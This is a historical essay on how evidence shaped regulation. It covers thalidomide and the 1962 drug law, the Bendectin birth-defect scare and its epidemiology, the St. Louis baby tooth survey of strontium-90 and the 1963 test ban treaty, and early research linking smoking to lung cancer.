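The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but approval was automatic if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete.

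She did not know about the malformed babies. In an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that she found the evidence closer to testimonials than to proper clinical data. In early 1961 she read about the nerve damage in a letter in a British medical journal, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta. Richardson-Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

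The 1938 law was strong enough to keep thalidomide out of the shops when an official as stubborn as Kelsey enforced it, but it did much less to control what companies did before approval. Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors as a clinical trial, and the doctors had passed them on to about 20,000 patients. The FDA had assumed that the trial involved a few dozen doctors. Tantibanchachai puts the number of pregnant patients at at least 207, and Swann puts it at over 600. Swann counts about 17 American babies with phocomelia from the drug. About ten of these cases came from the trial, and in the others the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

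### The bill that was waiting

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. His main interest was high prices and the patents that supported them, but witnesses also described misleading advertisements, and a former company executive said that some of the products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

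The news about thalidomide did not help him immediately. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had heard about the babies from a student and gone to Europe to see for herself. In April 1962 she told the FDA what she had found, and then told Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried a couple of reports, but nothing more came of it at the time.

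In July an aide to Kefauver gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal. An editor assigned it to Morton Mintz, who had never written about drugs, because the editor wanted a reporter with a capacity for outrage. Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that Kefauver had been fighting a "long, losing battle" for a stronger law. In his article of 15 July, Mintz wrote that Kelsey had "prevented what could have been an appalling American tragedy", and newspapers across the country took up the story. In August President Kennedy warned at a press conference that the drug might still be in Americans' medicine cabinets. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

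This speed is hard to explain without the press coverage. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government who has written about the FDA, said that Mintz's stories were not the only reason for the law but that "absent his reporting" the history is hard to imagine, according to an obituary of Mintz reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025). Congress had had access to the basic facts about the babies since the spring. The July article added an American heroine and the news that the drug had come close to American families. Kefauver's office also chose when to release the story.

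The law Congress passed only partly matched the thalidomide tragedy. The table compares its main provisions, as the FDA's histories describe them, with the thalidomide case.

| Provision | Where the idea came from | Relevance to thalidomide |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works, from well-controlled studies | Complaints at the hearings about ineffective drugs | Little, because thalidomide did work as a sedative |
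| FDA control of advertising for prescription drugs | Complaints at the hearings | Little in the United States, where the drug was never on sale |
| Closer FDA supervision of trials, with patients' informed consent | Stricter control of trials was already in the 1961 bill, and the FDA drafted further safeguards after the tragedy | High, because of the 20,000 trial patients |
| No sale until the FDA actively approves a drug | A known weakness of the 1938 law | High, because Kelsey's silence would have meant approval |
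| Limits on prices | Kefauver's original purpose | None, and Congress dropped them |

People often say that the tragedy decided when Congress acted and that the waiting bill supplied most of the resulting law. The evidence for the timing is very good, but the evidence about the content is more mixed. The requirement that drugs must work, which Swann calls the most important provision, came out of the earlier hearings. However, the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* states that Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the agency had drafted specifically to prevent another thalidomide. This doesn't contradict Swann's account, in which the 1961 bill already contained tighter control of trials. The idea of tighter control was probably there first, and the tragedy made it stronger and easier to pass.

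Kefauver also lost the price limits he had started with. Thalidomide gave Congress no reason to adopt them. Strictly speaking, it gave Congress no reason to require proof of effectiveness either, but supporters could present that requirement as protecting patients, which may be why it survived.

Britain is a useful comparison because it had no similar bill waiting and no independent body that checked the safety of new drugs. After the tragedy, the government set up the Committee on the Safety of Drugs in June 1963. The committee expected companies to follow guidelines for testing each drug at three doses on pregnant rabbits and on pregnant mice or rats, and for examining the fetuses. These tests addressed the actual fault much more directly than proof of effectiveness did. Botting has no doubt that they would have revealed the danger of thalidomide.

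The American requirement uncovered a different problem, which no malformed infant had pointed to. The law ordered a review of drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on the basis of safety alone. By 1984, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency had found about a third of them ineffective. Companies and patients also paid a price. The FDA had approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and approved 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai, and critics argued that the new rules held back useful medicines and made them more expensive. (Some of the missing drugs were presumably ones that would not have worked.)

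The cases of a handful of malformed American infants had helped pass a law that made controlled comparisons of many patients the standard of proof for new drugs. In the next great scare about a drug in pregnancy, such comparisons existed, but they did not keep the drug on the market.

### Bendectin

The FDA approved Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, in 1956. It contained an antihistamine, vitamin B6 and, until 1976, a drug against spasms. Its maker, Richardson-Merrell, had tried to sell thalidomide. At Bendectin's peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant American women took it, according to Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues (2014), in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*.

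From the late 1960s, doctors wrote to medical journals about individual babies with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin. One of these doctors, Patterson, described an infant with malformed limbs and eight years later concluded that the drug might not be safe in pregnancy. Newspapers picked up such reports, and law firms ran publicity campaigns. Slaughter and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, think the memory of thalidomide made the early reports frightening. Doctors who remembered the thalidomide cases of 1961 had good reason to take a baby with malformed limbs seriously.

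Babies like these were bound to be born even if the pill was harmless. Brent (1995) estimated in *Bendectin* that women took the drug in 30 million pregnancies. Among 30 million pregnancies without any drug, one would expect about 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs and 240,000 with malformed hearts. So thousands of mothers who had taken Bendectin had an affected child, and any of these families could reasonably have suspected a connection.

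### What the studies found

Well before the first major lawsuit came to court in January 1980, epidemiologists had compared women who took Bendectin with women who did not. Brent tabulates 13 cohort studies, which follow exposed and unexposed pregnancies and count the malformed babies in each group. Six had appeared by the end of 1979 and twelve by the end of 1983. The first six covered about 6,450 exposed pregnancies, and their relative risks of malformation ranged from 0.48 to 1.05.

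In September 1980 an FDA advisory committee reviewed 13 epidemiological studies. Eleven found no association, and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data as a whole did not show a link, though it recommended a leaflet for patients and narrower use of the drug.

Positive results of this sort are hard to avoid when researchers look at many defects. A large study in northern California followed 31,564 newborns and found an odds ratio of 1.0 for Bendectin and major malformations overall. It also tested 58 categories of defect, and three of them, including an abnormally small head, were statistically associated with the drug, with odds ratios of about 5. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three such results in 58 tests. Researchers can tell a chance result from a real one by testing the same defect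 again in new data. For example, a 1979 study of heart defects gave an odds ratio of 1.8, but a 1985 repeat involving one of the same researchers gave 1.09.

McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues (1994), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, pooled 16 cohort studies and 11 case–control studies. The relative risk for any malformation was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). For limb defects the pooled estimate was 1.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The usual rate of limb defects is about one in 3,000, so even if Bendectin caused all of that small excess, it would add only about one case per 27,000 exposed pregnancies.

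Neither these studies nor any others could prove that Bendectin never harmed a child. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* describes a large, much later cohort study in Quebec that reported more major malformations, including spina bifida, after exposure in the first three months. Because a couple of dozen other studies together found no increase, the Quebec result justifies continued monitoring but not reviving the accusation.

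Some of the people who assembled the evidence had a stake in it. Brent had testified for the maker in four lawsuits, and the maker's lawyers reviewed his manuscript. Lamm, who worked on the 1994 analysis, is also on Brent's list of defence witnesses. But the underlying studies came from many research groups, and the FDA's committee had reached the same conclusion in 1980, so the argument does not depend on their judgement alone.

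### Lawsuits, and a withdrawal

By 1983 more than 300 lawsuits were pending. The families blamed Bendectin for missing limbs, heart defects, cleft palates and malformed genitals, and Brent's list of the alleged injuries also includes mental disability, club feet and hereditary conditions. The two discoverers of the thalidomide link testified on opposite sides, Lenz for the maker and McBride for the families. McBride had also done animal experiments on Bendectin, and an Australian medical tribunal later found that he had falsified research on another drug. He had been right about thalidomide on the basis of three babies, but the evidence indicates that he was wrong about Bendectin.

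Jurors in these cases had to decide whether the pill had harmed one particular child. Epidemiologists would estimate the share of affected children in the exposed group who would have been healthy without the drug. For a relative risk *RR*, that share is (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*. With a relative risk of 13, as in McBride's letter on thalidomide, it is 92%, so the drug very probably caused any given child's malformation. With a relative risk of 1.11 it would be 10%, and with 1 or less it is zero. A jury can't tell these situations apart by looking at a child with a malformed arm.

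The maker stopped producing Bendectin in 1983, citing financial reasons. Its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal. The FDA determined in 1983 and again in 1999 that the maker had not withdrawn the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*.

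If Bendectin had been an important cause of birth defects, they should have become rarer after its withdrawal. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, compared national sales figures with the rates of specific defects from 1970 to 1992 and found no change that matched the end of Bendectin use. Slaughter and colleagues report that birth defects were as common in 1985–1987 as in the peak years of 1978–1980.

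American hospitals admitted 7 women for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy per 1,000 live births from 1974 to 1980, and 15 to 16 from 1981 to 1987. With about 3.7 million births a year, that is roughly 30,000 extra admissions annually. The second period begins before the withdrawal, but that matters little because sales had already been falling. A more serious problem is that hospitals may have changed their habits for other reasons. The best evidence against this comes from Canada, where the same combination stayed on sale. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports that admissions there did not show the same rise. It gives a threefold American increase between 1983 and 1988, which is larger than the doubling in the other sources. There are anecdotal reports that some frightened women ended their pregnancies, though nobody knows how many. American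 women had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved the same two ingredients under the name Diclegis.

### Telling the cases apart

Someone who had only the early case reports could not have distinguished Bendectin from thalidomide. In both cases doctors described babies with malformed limbs whose mothers had taken a common drug. Knowing what share of these mothers had taken it doesn't settle the question either. Weicker found Contergan (thalidomide) in five of his 20 case histories, or 25%. If a researcher had collected 20 affected American babies in the late 1970s, about five of their mothers would have taken Bendectin even if it was harmless, because a quarter of all pregnant women took it. A share of 25% would be alarming only if far fewer women in general took the drug in early pregnancy, so researchers also have to ask the mothers of healthy babies whether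 they took it.

| Check | Thalidomide | Bendectin |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defects become more common as the drug spread? | Yes, tenfold in Hamburg by Lenz's estimate | No |
| Did the affected babies have a recognisable set of defects? | Yes, mainly of the limbs and ears | No, many unrelated defects |
| Were defects more common among exposed babies than others? | Almost 20% against about 1.5% | Relative risk of 0.95 |
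| Did defects become rarer after the withdrawal? | Yes, rapidly | No |

The quickest check for Bendectin was whether birth defects had become more common. A drug that a quarter of mothers take would make birth defects four times as common if it multiplied their risk by 13, and 25% more common if it doubled the risk. Either increase would have been noticeable in the national records, which went back to 1970 and could be checked without withdrawing the drug. But this check would miss a relative risk of 1.1, which would add only 2.5%, and it is useless for a drug that few women take. Comparing exposed with unexposed mothers works in both situations, so it would have distinguished thalidomide from Bendectin most reliably. That comparison was at least partly available for Bendectin before the first major trial.

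McBride was still right not to wait for a cohort study. His hospital stopped using thalidomide five days after the third baby, and it lost only a sedative that it could replace. When Bendectin was withdrawn, pregnant women lost the only approved treatment for severe nausea. The first doctors who wrote to the journals about Bendectin were also right to raise the question, since a letter takes little effort and might have been the first warning of another thalidomide. The damage came later, when lawyers and some expert witnesses kept presenting individual children as proof after several thousand exposed pregnancies had shown no increase in malformations.

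## Strontium-90 in children's teeth and the 1963 test ban

Everyone knew where the fallout from nuclear tests came from, but nobody could point to a child it had made ill, whereas in the thalidomide epidemic doctors could see the harm to babies and had to find its cause. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was building up in children's bodies, but a baby tooth that contains it looks normal. Families in and around St. Louis, Missouri, gave scientists about 320,000 baby teeth to test, and many accounts credit these teeth with bringing about the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere.

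### From bomb tests to teeth

A nuclear explosion throws radioactive material, including strontium-90, into the stratosphere, and rain and snow slowly bring it down. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so grass takes up both from the soil, cows pass both into their milk, and children build both into their bones and teeth. According to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public by the survey's organisers, about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk. Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years, so it keeps emitting radiation long after a child has swallowed it.

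The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, had been measuring strontium-90 in human bone since the early 1950s. But the bone came mainly from autopsies, and the samples were few and erratic. In August 1958, the biochemist Kalckar's *An International Milk Teeth Radiation Census* proposed that health agencies in every country collect milk teeth instead. Kalckar offered no opinion on the tests, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, a history based on the survey's archive.

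Bone constantly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so its composition reflects what the mother and baby ate around the time of birth. Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so those that fell out in 1958 reflected conditions around 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb tests. Families were throwing these teeth away, and scientists had to collect them quickly to have a baseline.

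Harold Rosenthal, who ran the survey's laboratory at Washington University's dental school, later worked out how closely teeth follow milk. He measured strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium (one picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute). In Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, the crown of a baby incisor forms 32% before birth and 68% after it. The mother's diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk does, but her body favours calcium, so the ratio in the fetus is only 18% of the ratio in her diet. A bottle-fed baby lives on milk and discriminates much less, keeping about 80%. The expected ratio of tooth to milk is therefore

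0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64.

The measured ratio was 0.63. Rosenthal had chosen the 80% as an intermediate value between other estimates, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. Still, the measurements for teeth and milk fell on a straight line, so anyone with the milk figures could have estimated the strontium-90 in teeth fairly well.

### Collecting the teeth

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, took up Kalckar's idea in December 1958. The US Public Health Service had tested milk in five cities and found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. The Public Health Service funded a laboratory with a five-year grant of $197,454, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*.

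Volunteers sent forms home with schoolchildren and left copies in libraries, churches, dental surgeries and drugstores. Appeals for teeth also ran on children's television. Each child who sent a tooth received a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In one month of 1960, 10,000 teeth arrived.

A form recorded when and where the child was born and whether the mother had used a bottle. A volunteer dentist examined each tooth. The staff then combined similar teeth, ground them up and measured the mixture, because one tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure accurately with the methods of the time. Rytomaa's later Finnish study, *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, used 2,662 teeth to make 73 samples. Although a baby tooth is a vivid object, the survey's evidence was statistical, because every result was an average over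 a group of children and no parent could learn what was in their own child's tooth.

Volunteers made mistakes, and one dentist complained of cards packed upside down and backwards. If some teeth were recorded under the wrong birth year, the years would have looked more alike than they were, which would have hidden part of the rise in strontium-90.

### Threefold, fiftyfold, a hundredfold

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Strontium-90 in the incisors of bottle-fed children rose from 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium for those born in the second half of 1951 to 0.588 for those born in the second half of 1954, or 3.1 times as much. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) gives these figures. The popular statement that levels "almost tripled" probably comes from the same paper.

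Other accounts give much larger increases, mostly because they compare different years.

| Reported rise | Birth years compared | Did the result come before the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Late 1951 and late 1954 | Yes, in 1961 |
| 14 times (0.18 to 2.56 picocuries) | 1949 and 1957 | Yes, by spring 1963 |
| More than 30 times | 1947 and 1958 | No, in 1966 |
| 50 times, or a range of 20 to 80 | 1950 and 1963 | No, in the late 1960s |
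| 100 times | 1945 and 1965 | No |

The fourteenfold rise is calculated from Rytomaa's figures. The thirtyfold rise appears in *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study*, a donor newsletter from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and the fiftyfold rise in Mangano's *Incisors in the heartland* (2011). Alvarez and Mangano give the range of 20 to 80, and Washington University in St. Louis gives the hundredfold rise.

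These figures may all be correct, but the ratio depends heavily on the starting year, because milk contained almost no strontium-90 before 1950. In Rosenthal's data, the average for incisors peaked at 10.6 picocuries in children born in late 1963 and early 1964, 56 times the level Reiss found for late 1951. If the starting level had been 0.1 instead of 0.188, the peak would have been 106 times higher, although the children born then would have absorbed the same amount. The 10.6 picocuries is therefore more informative than either ratio.

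The fiftyfold rise cannot have persuaded anyone to sign or ratify the treaty, because a child born in 1963 would not lose an incisor until about 1969 or 1970. The historian Luke Ritter writes in the Missouri Encyclopedia that the survey announced in 1963 that children's uptake of strontium-90 had increased thirtyfold since 1951. But the children whose incisors had fallen out by then were mostly born before 1958, and their levels had risen about half as much, so the announcement probably relied partly on other evidence, such as projections from milk.

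### Exposure and harm

The teeth proved that children were absorbing strontium-90 and that the amount had risen. Almost no strontium-90 occurs naturally, so its presence alone pointed to nuclear explosions. The amounts also followed the timing of the tests. In Helsinki, where researchers collected teeth independently, the average rose from 1.8 picocuries for children born in 1956 to 2.6 for those born in 1958. It then stayed level for two or three years, while the main nuclear powers were not testing above ground. After the tests of 1961 and 1962, it reached 6.8 for children born in 1963. Because the level stopped rising when testing paused, this is better evidence than a match between two steady trends, like the one in the British ozone graph. Danish researchers tested about 10,000 teeth and also found a rise.

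The survey also found that teeth from children born in eastern Texas and New Orleans in 1957 contained 23% more strontium-90 than those from St. Louis, while teeth from California contained about half as much.

People feared cancer. *Newsweek* wrote in 1956 that testing might already have doomed "countless of the world's children to inescapable and incurable cancer". Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president that year, called strontium-90 "the most dreadful poison in the world". By 1960 *Newsweek* was more careful, writing that no one could say with certainty whether the children of St. Louis were liable to develop cancer.

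People had good reason to suspect that strontium-90 was dangerous. It settles in bone, next to the marrow where blood cells form, and scientists already knew that large doses of radiation cause cancer. But the doses from fallout were small. One laboratory estimate from the mid-1950s put the dose to adult bone from strontium-90 at about 0.002 roentgen a year, perhaps a fiftieth of what people receive from natural sources. Children absorbed more than adults, and levels kept rising for several years after that estimate.

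The argument was about what small doses do. The Public Health Service assumed that radiation is harmless below a threshold, and calculated that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would expose a person to about a quarter of the safe amount. Many physicists rejected the threshold. They thought that risk might fall in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero, in which case a tiny risk to each person would still cause some deaths in a large population. Both sides could therefore accept every measurement from the teeth and still disagree about whether anyone would die. According to the Appendix, most experts now accept the model without a threshold. This favours the physicists, although researchers still find it very hard to measure the effects of such small doses directly.

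In 2002 a federal study estimated that worldwide fallout had caused about 15,000 cancer deaths among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000. Even if all those deaths had occurred among the 160 million Americans of the mid-1950s, that would be fewer than one extra death for every 10,000 people, about 2,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. No doctor could have noticed such a small increase. The estimate is disputed. Alvarez and Mangano object that the study left out radiation from particles people had swallowed or inhaled, including strontium-90. They also cite the economist Keith Meyers, who estimated 395,000 to 695,000 excess deaths from the Nevada tests alone, about 26 to 46 times the federal figure.

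Of the substances in fallout, researchers have estimated the harm from iodine-131 in the most detail. In 1999 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in Americans who were under 20 at the time. Like strontium-90, it reaches children through milk, but it loses half its radioactivity in eight days and leaves no lasting record in a tooth. Strontium-90 was the easiest part of the fallout to find years later, but not necessarily the most harmful.

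The survey never investigated whether its donors became ill. Yvonne Logan, who took over its operations in the early 1960s, said that the committee had wanted to follow the children for 10 to 15 years, but the laboratory could not accurately test single teeth. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects to expect from the levels of around 1970 were "unknown at present".

### Did the survey bring about the treaty?

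Accounts of the survey often say that it persuaded President Kennedy to negotiate or sign the treaty. The dates make this hard to believe.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October 1958 | Test-ban talks open in Geneva |
| December 1958 | The Baby Tooth Survey begins |
| November 1961 | Reiss publishes the first results |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 12 February 1963 | Talks resume in Geneva |
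| 25 July 1963 | Negotiators initial the treaty in Moscow |
| 26 July 1963 | Kennedy explains the treaty on television |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign it in Moscow |
| Later in August 1963 | Eric Reiss, Louise Reiss's husband, testifies to the Senate |
| 24 September 1963 | The Senate approves the treaty by 80 votes to 19 |

The test ban talks began about two months before the tooth survey. Senator Humphrey (1959), in *Shall the United States Resume Nuclear Tests?*, told the Senate in August 1959 that they had already lasted almost ten months. The main obstacle was inspection, on which evidence about children's teeth had no bearing. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspectors each could send to the other's territory.

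The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and is usually thought to have made both leaders more willing to compromise. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections, and finished within two weeks. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had strong reasons to reach this agreement even without the tooth survey in St. Louis.

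In his address of 26 July, Kennedy gave fallout as one of four reasons for the treaty. He spoke of children "with cancer in their bones". He accepted that their number might seem statistically small beside natural hazards, but denied that this was "a statistical issue". He didn't mention the survey. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that when Kennedy learned that rain brings fallout down, he asked whether it was in the rain outside the window, and then said nothing for several minutes. Kennedy may also have known about the teeth, since Alvarez and Mangano write that the results went to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with him. Louise Reiss's son remembered that the president telephoned her at home. These recollections support the view that the survey reinforced a concern Kennedy already had. That concern also had other sources, including the government's own measurements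 of milk.

The survey had a better chance of influencing the Senate. Eric Reiss cited the build-up of fallout in people as a critical reason to support the treaty. Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University and a founder of the committee, recalled in 1997 that parents sent senators masses of letters. He thought the senators were impressed less by the parents' fear than by their knowledge, because the parents "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain the danger.

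Commoner was describing his own success more than thirty years later. The treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the senators voting, or 66 of 99, so the letters were decisive only if they changed at least 15 votes. That is possible, since Time reported that several senators who had supported the treaty in committee reserved the right to change their minds. But the letters' arguments also came from sources other than the survey. *Relevant Information*, an August 1963 editorial in the Harvard Crimson, urged senators to consider new official figures showing that the strontium-90 in American milk had doubled within a year.

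Historians who have studied the survey are more cautious about its influence than many of the institutions that celebrate it. Ritter writes that grassroots activism and the survey "probably contributed" to the temporary halt in testing under President Eisenhower, and that the announcement of 1963 "preceded" the treaty's swift passage. The survey had no results until 1961, so the claim about Eisenhower can refer only to the campaign. The title of Ritter's St. Louis Community College talk, *How Baby Teeth Stopped Atomic Bomb Tests*, is bolder. Michael Egan's biography *Barry Commoner and the Science of Survival* presents the survey as part of Commoner's larger effort to give citizens the scientific information they needed to judge policy. On this reading, the survey's main achievement was an informed public, which helped make the treaty possible, among other things.

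The treaty dealt with fallout, but Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge that it did not slow the nuclear build-up. The United States conducted most of its tests underground and continued them until 1992. Parents who had worried about milk got most of what they wanted, but people who had joined the campaign to end the arms race did not. They could also no longer use the argument that had moved the most people.

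### What families added

The Atomic Energy Commission had also studied children's remains through a secret programme called Project Sunshine. It collected more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The parents in St. Louis knew why scientists wanted their children's teeth and chose to send them.

In the letters in the archive, one child began "Dear Science" and another asked for the fifty cents that the tooth fairy would have paid. Some parents joked about brothers trying to work their teeth loose for a button, while others asked what strontium-90 was doing to their children, or whether freezing milk would remove it. Women made up more than half of the committee's 185 founding members, and female volunteers ran the collections in schools and catalogued the teeth.

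Participation gave families a reason to follow the results. They had filled in the forms, the children wore the buttons, and the booklet explained in plain words how the bomb tests could affect their milk. This may have made them trust the findings more than they would have trusted an official report, but the evidence is indirect because nobody surveyed the parents about their trust before and after they took part. Families who sent teeth may also have trusted the scientists already.

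It probably also helped that the committee never took an official position on testing, though many of its members opposed it. Commoner wrote in a letter that the committee's purpose was to give people the facts "so that people can decide for themselves". Alvarez and Mangano describe the survey as deliberately combining research with a political movement. A sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the organisers' opposition to testing had affected their results, and the best answer was that laboratories in other countries had found the same pattern.

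Those laboratories did not need a popular campaign to measure accurately. The Helsinki teeth, for example, came from school dental clinics. Public participation did more for understanding than for accuracy, and it can also help people accept good news. A Swiss programme has collected milk teeth since the 1950s, with some interruption, and according to *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, the public received it well. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the programme strongly reassured people that strontium-90 had not significantly contaminated their food.

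### The teeth in storage

In 2001 staff at Washington University found about 100,000 untested teeth, still in their envelopes with the donors' cards. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a group directed by Mangano that campaigns against nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rejected the group's claims about the health effects of reactors.

Many of the donors were now old enough to have developed cancer, so the stored teeth could be used to compare strontium-90 levels with later cancer, which the original survey could not do. In 2011 Mangano and Janette Sherman compared 20 incisors from men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with 40 incisors from men who were healthy at that age. All the men were born between 1958 and 1960 and had been bottle-fed in St. Louis. The teeth of those who died contained more than twice as much strontium-90,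 a statistically significant difference.

If a result like this held up, it would link harm to exposure in the same individuals, which the original survey never did. But there were only 20 cases, cancer before 50 has many causes, and a gap that large would be surprising if the federal estimate of 15,000 deaths is even roughly right. Mangano himself called the findings "not yet conclusive", and he and Alvarez wrote in 2021 that nobody had tried to replicate them. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) used the old measurements to estimate the national toll. Such an estimate has to assume how much harm a given dose does, because the teeth show only the dose.

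The largest study of the stored teeth is at Harvard, where the epidemiologist Marc Weisskopf received a five-year federal grant in 2019. His team is tracing the donors, who were born between 1946 and 1965, and testing their memory and thinking. According to the newsletter, the teeth came from an estimated 35,000 people, of whom just over 5,000 have joined the study. The team has invited 1,000 of these participants to send blood, water and toenail clippings. *Psychological Medicine* has accepted the team's first paper.

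This study can link a person's tooth to that person's health sixty years later. However, its grant is for research on metals such as lead, so it may produce more evidence about those metals than about fallout. It also includes only donors who survived, could be found and agreed to take part, so it would miss any whom fallout killed early.

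## Hazards known only through statistics

The scientists in St. Louis measured how much strontium-90 a group of children had absorbed, but they never found out whether it made any of them ill. Researchers did link cigarettes, leaded petrol and fine particles in the air to harm, but they could do so only by comparing large groups, because nothing about an individual patient showed what had caused the illness.

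### Tobacco

Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some specialists attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others thought it was real and suspected tobacco or air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. Cars and cigarettes had spread over the same decades, so the trend fit either explanation. Kennaway relied on statistical correlations to connect the rise with smoking, but according to *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because people did not yet accept that kind of argument.

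In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, who later proposed the nine criteria for causal claims, describe interviews with 709 lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals. For comparison with each one, the interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

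Nearly all the men smoked, whether or not they had lung cancer. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases (4.2%). The odds ratio is about 14, as strong as the link McBride reported between thalidomide and malformations. Yet no doctor could have seen this on the wards, because 25 men with other diseases would have included about one non-smoker, and 25 men with lung cancer usually none.

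The figure of 14 is also fragile, since two more non-smokers among the cancer patients would have halved it. The amount people smoked was better evidence. Among male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it. Doll and Hill estimated that the risk was about 6 times a non-smoker's at three cigarettes a day, 19 times at ten, 26 times at twenty and 49 times at thirty-five. They called these figures speculative because they had to assume that their patients without lung cancer smoked like Londoners in general.

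The interviewers almost always knew which patients had cancer, and might have exaggerated those patients' smoking. To check, Doll and Hill looked at 209 patients whose doctors had wrongly suspected lung cancer, and whom the interviewers had questioned under the same false impression. Only 16 of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 174 of the 709 who had the disease, and the difference remained after allowing for age and sex. Doll and Hill also reported two results that fit less well. The lung cancer patients said they inhaled slightly less often than the others, and deaths from the disease had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was an important cause, because the habit came before the disease and they could not think of anything that would lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later.

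In 1954 fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations placed an advertisement in American newspapers, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology* quotes its claim that there was "no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is". The companies added that the statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. This was a fair objection to the parallel national trends, which Doll and Hill had themselves called no more than suggestive. It was a weak objection to their hospital study, because the patients in both groups had lived under the same modern conditions.

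The heads of the largest American companies also set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee that year with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could amplify the sceptics and create controversy. Statistical evidence is easy to attack in this way because a company can go on demanding proof indefinitely. In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, Korteweg (1956) accepted that nobody would ever be able to prove mathematically that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought people should act anyway, because the signs were strong and another main cause was highly improbable.

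Korteweg took seriously one objection, that researchers who start from patients may choose the wrong people to compare them with. Doll and Hill had already begun a study that avoided this problem. They asked 40,701 British doctors about their smoking and then tracked which of them died, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes.

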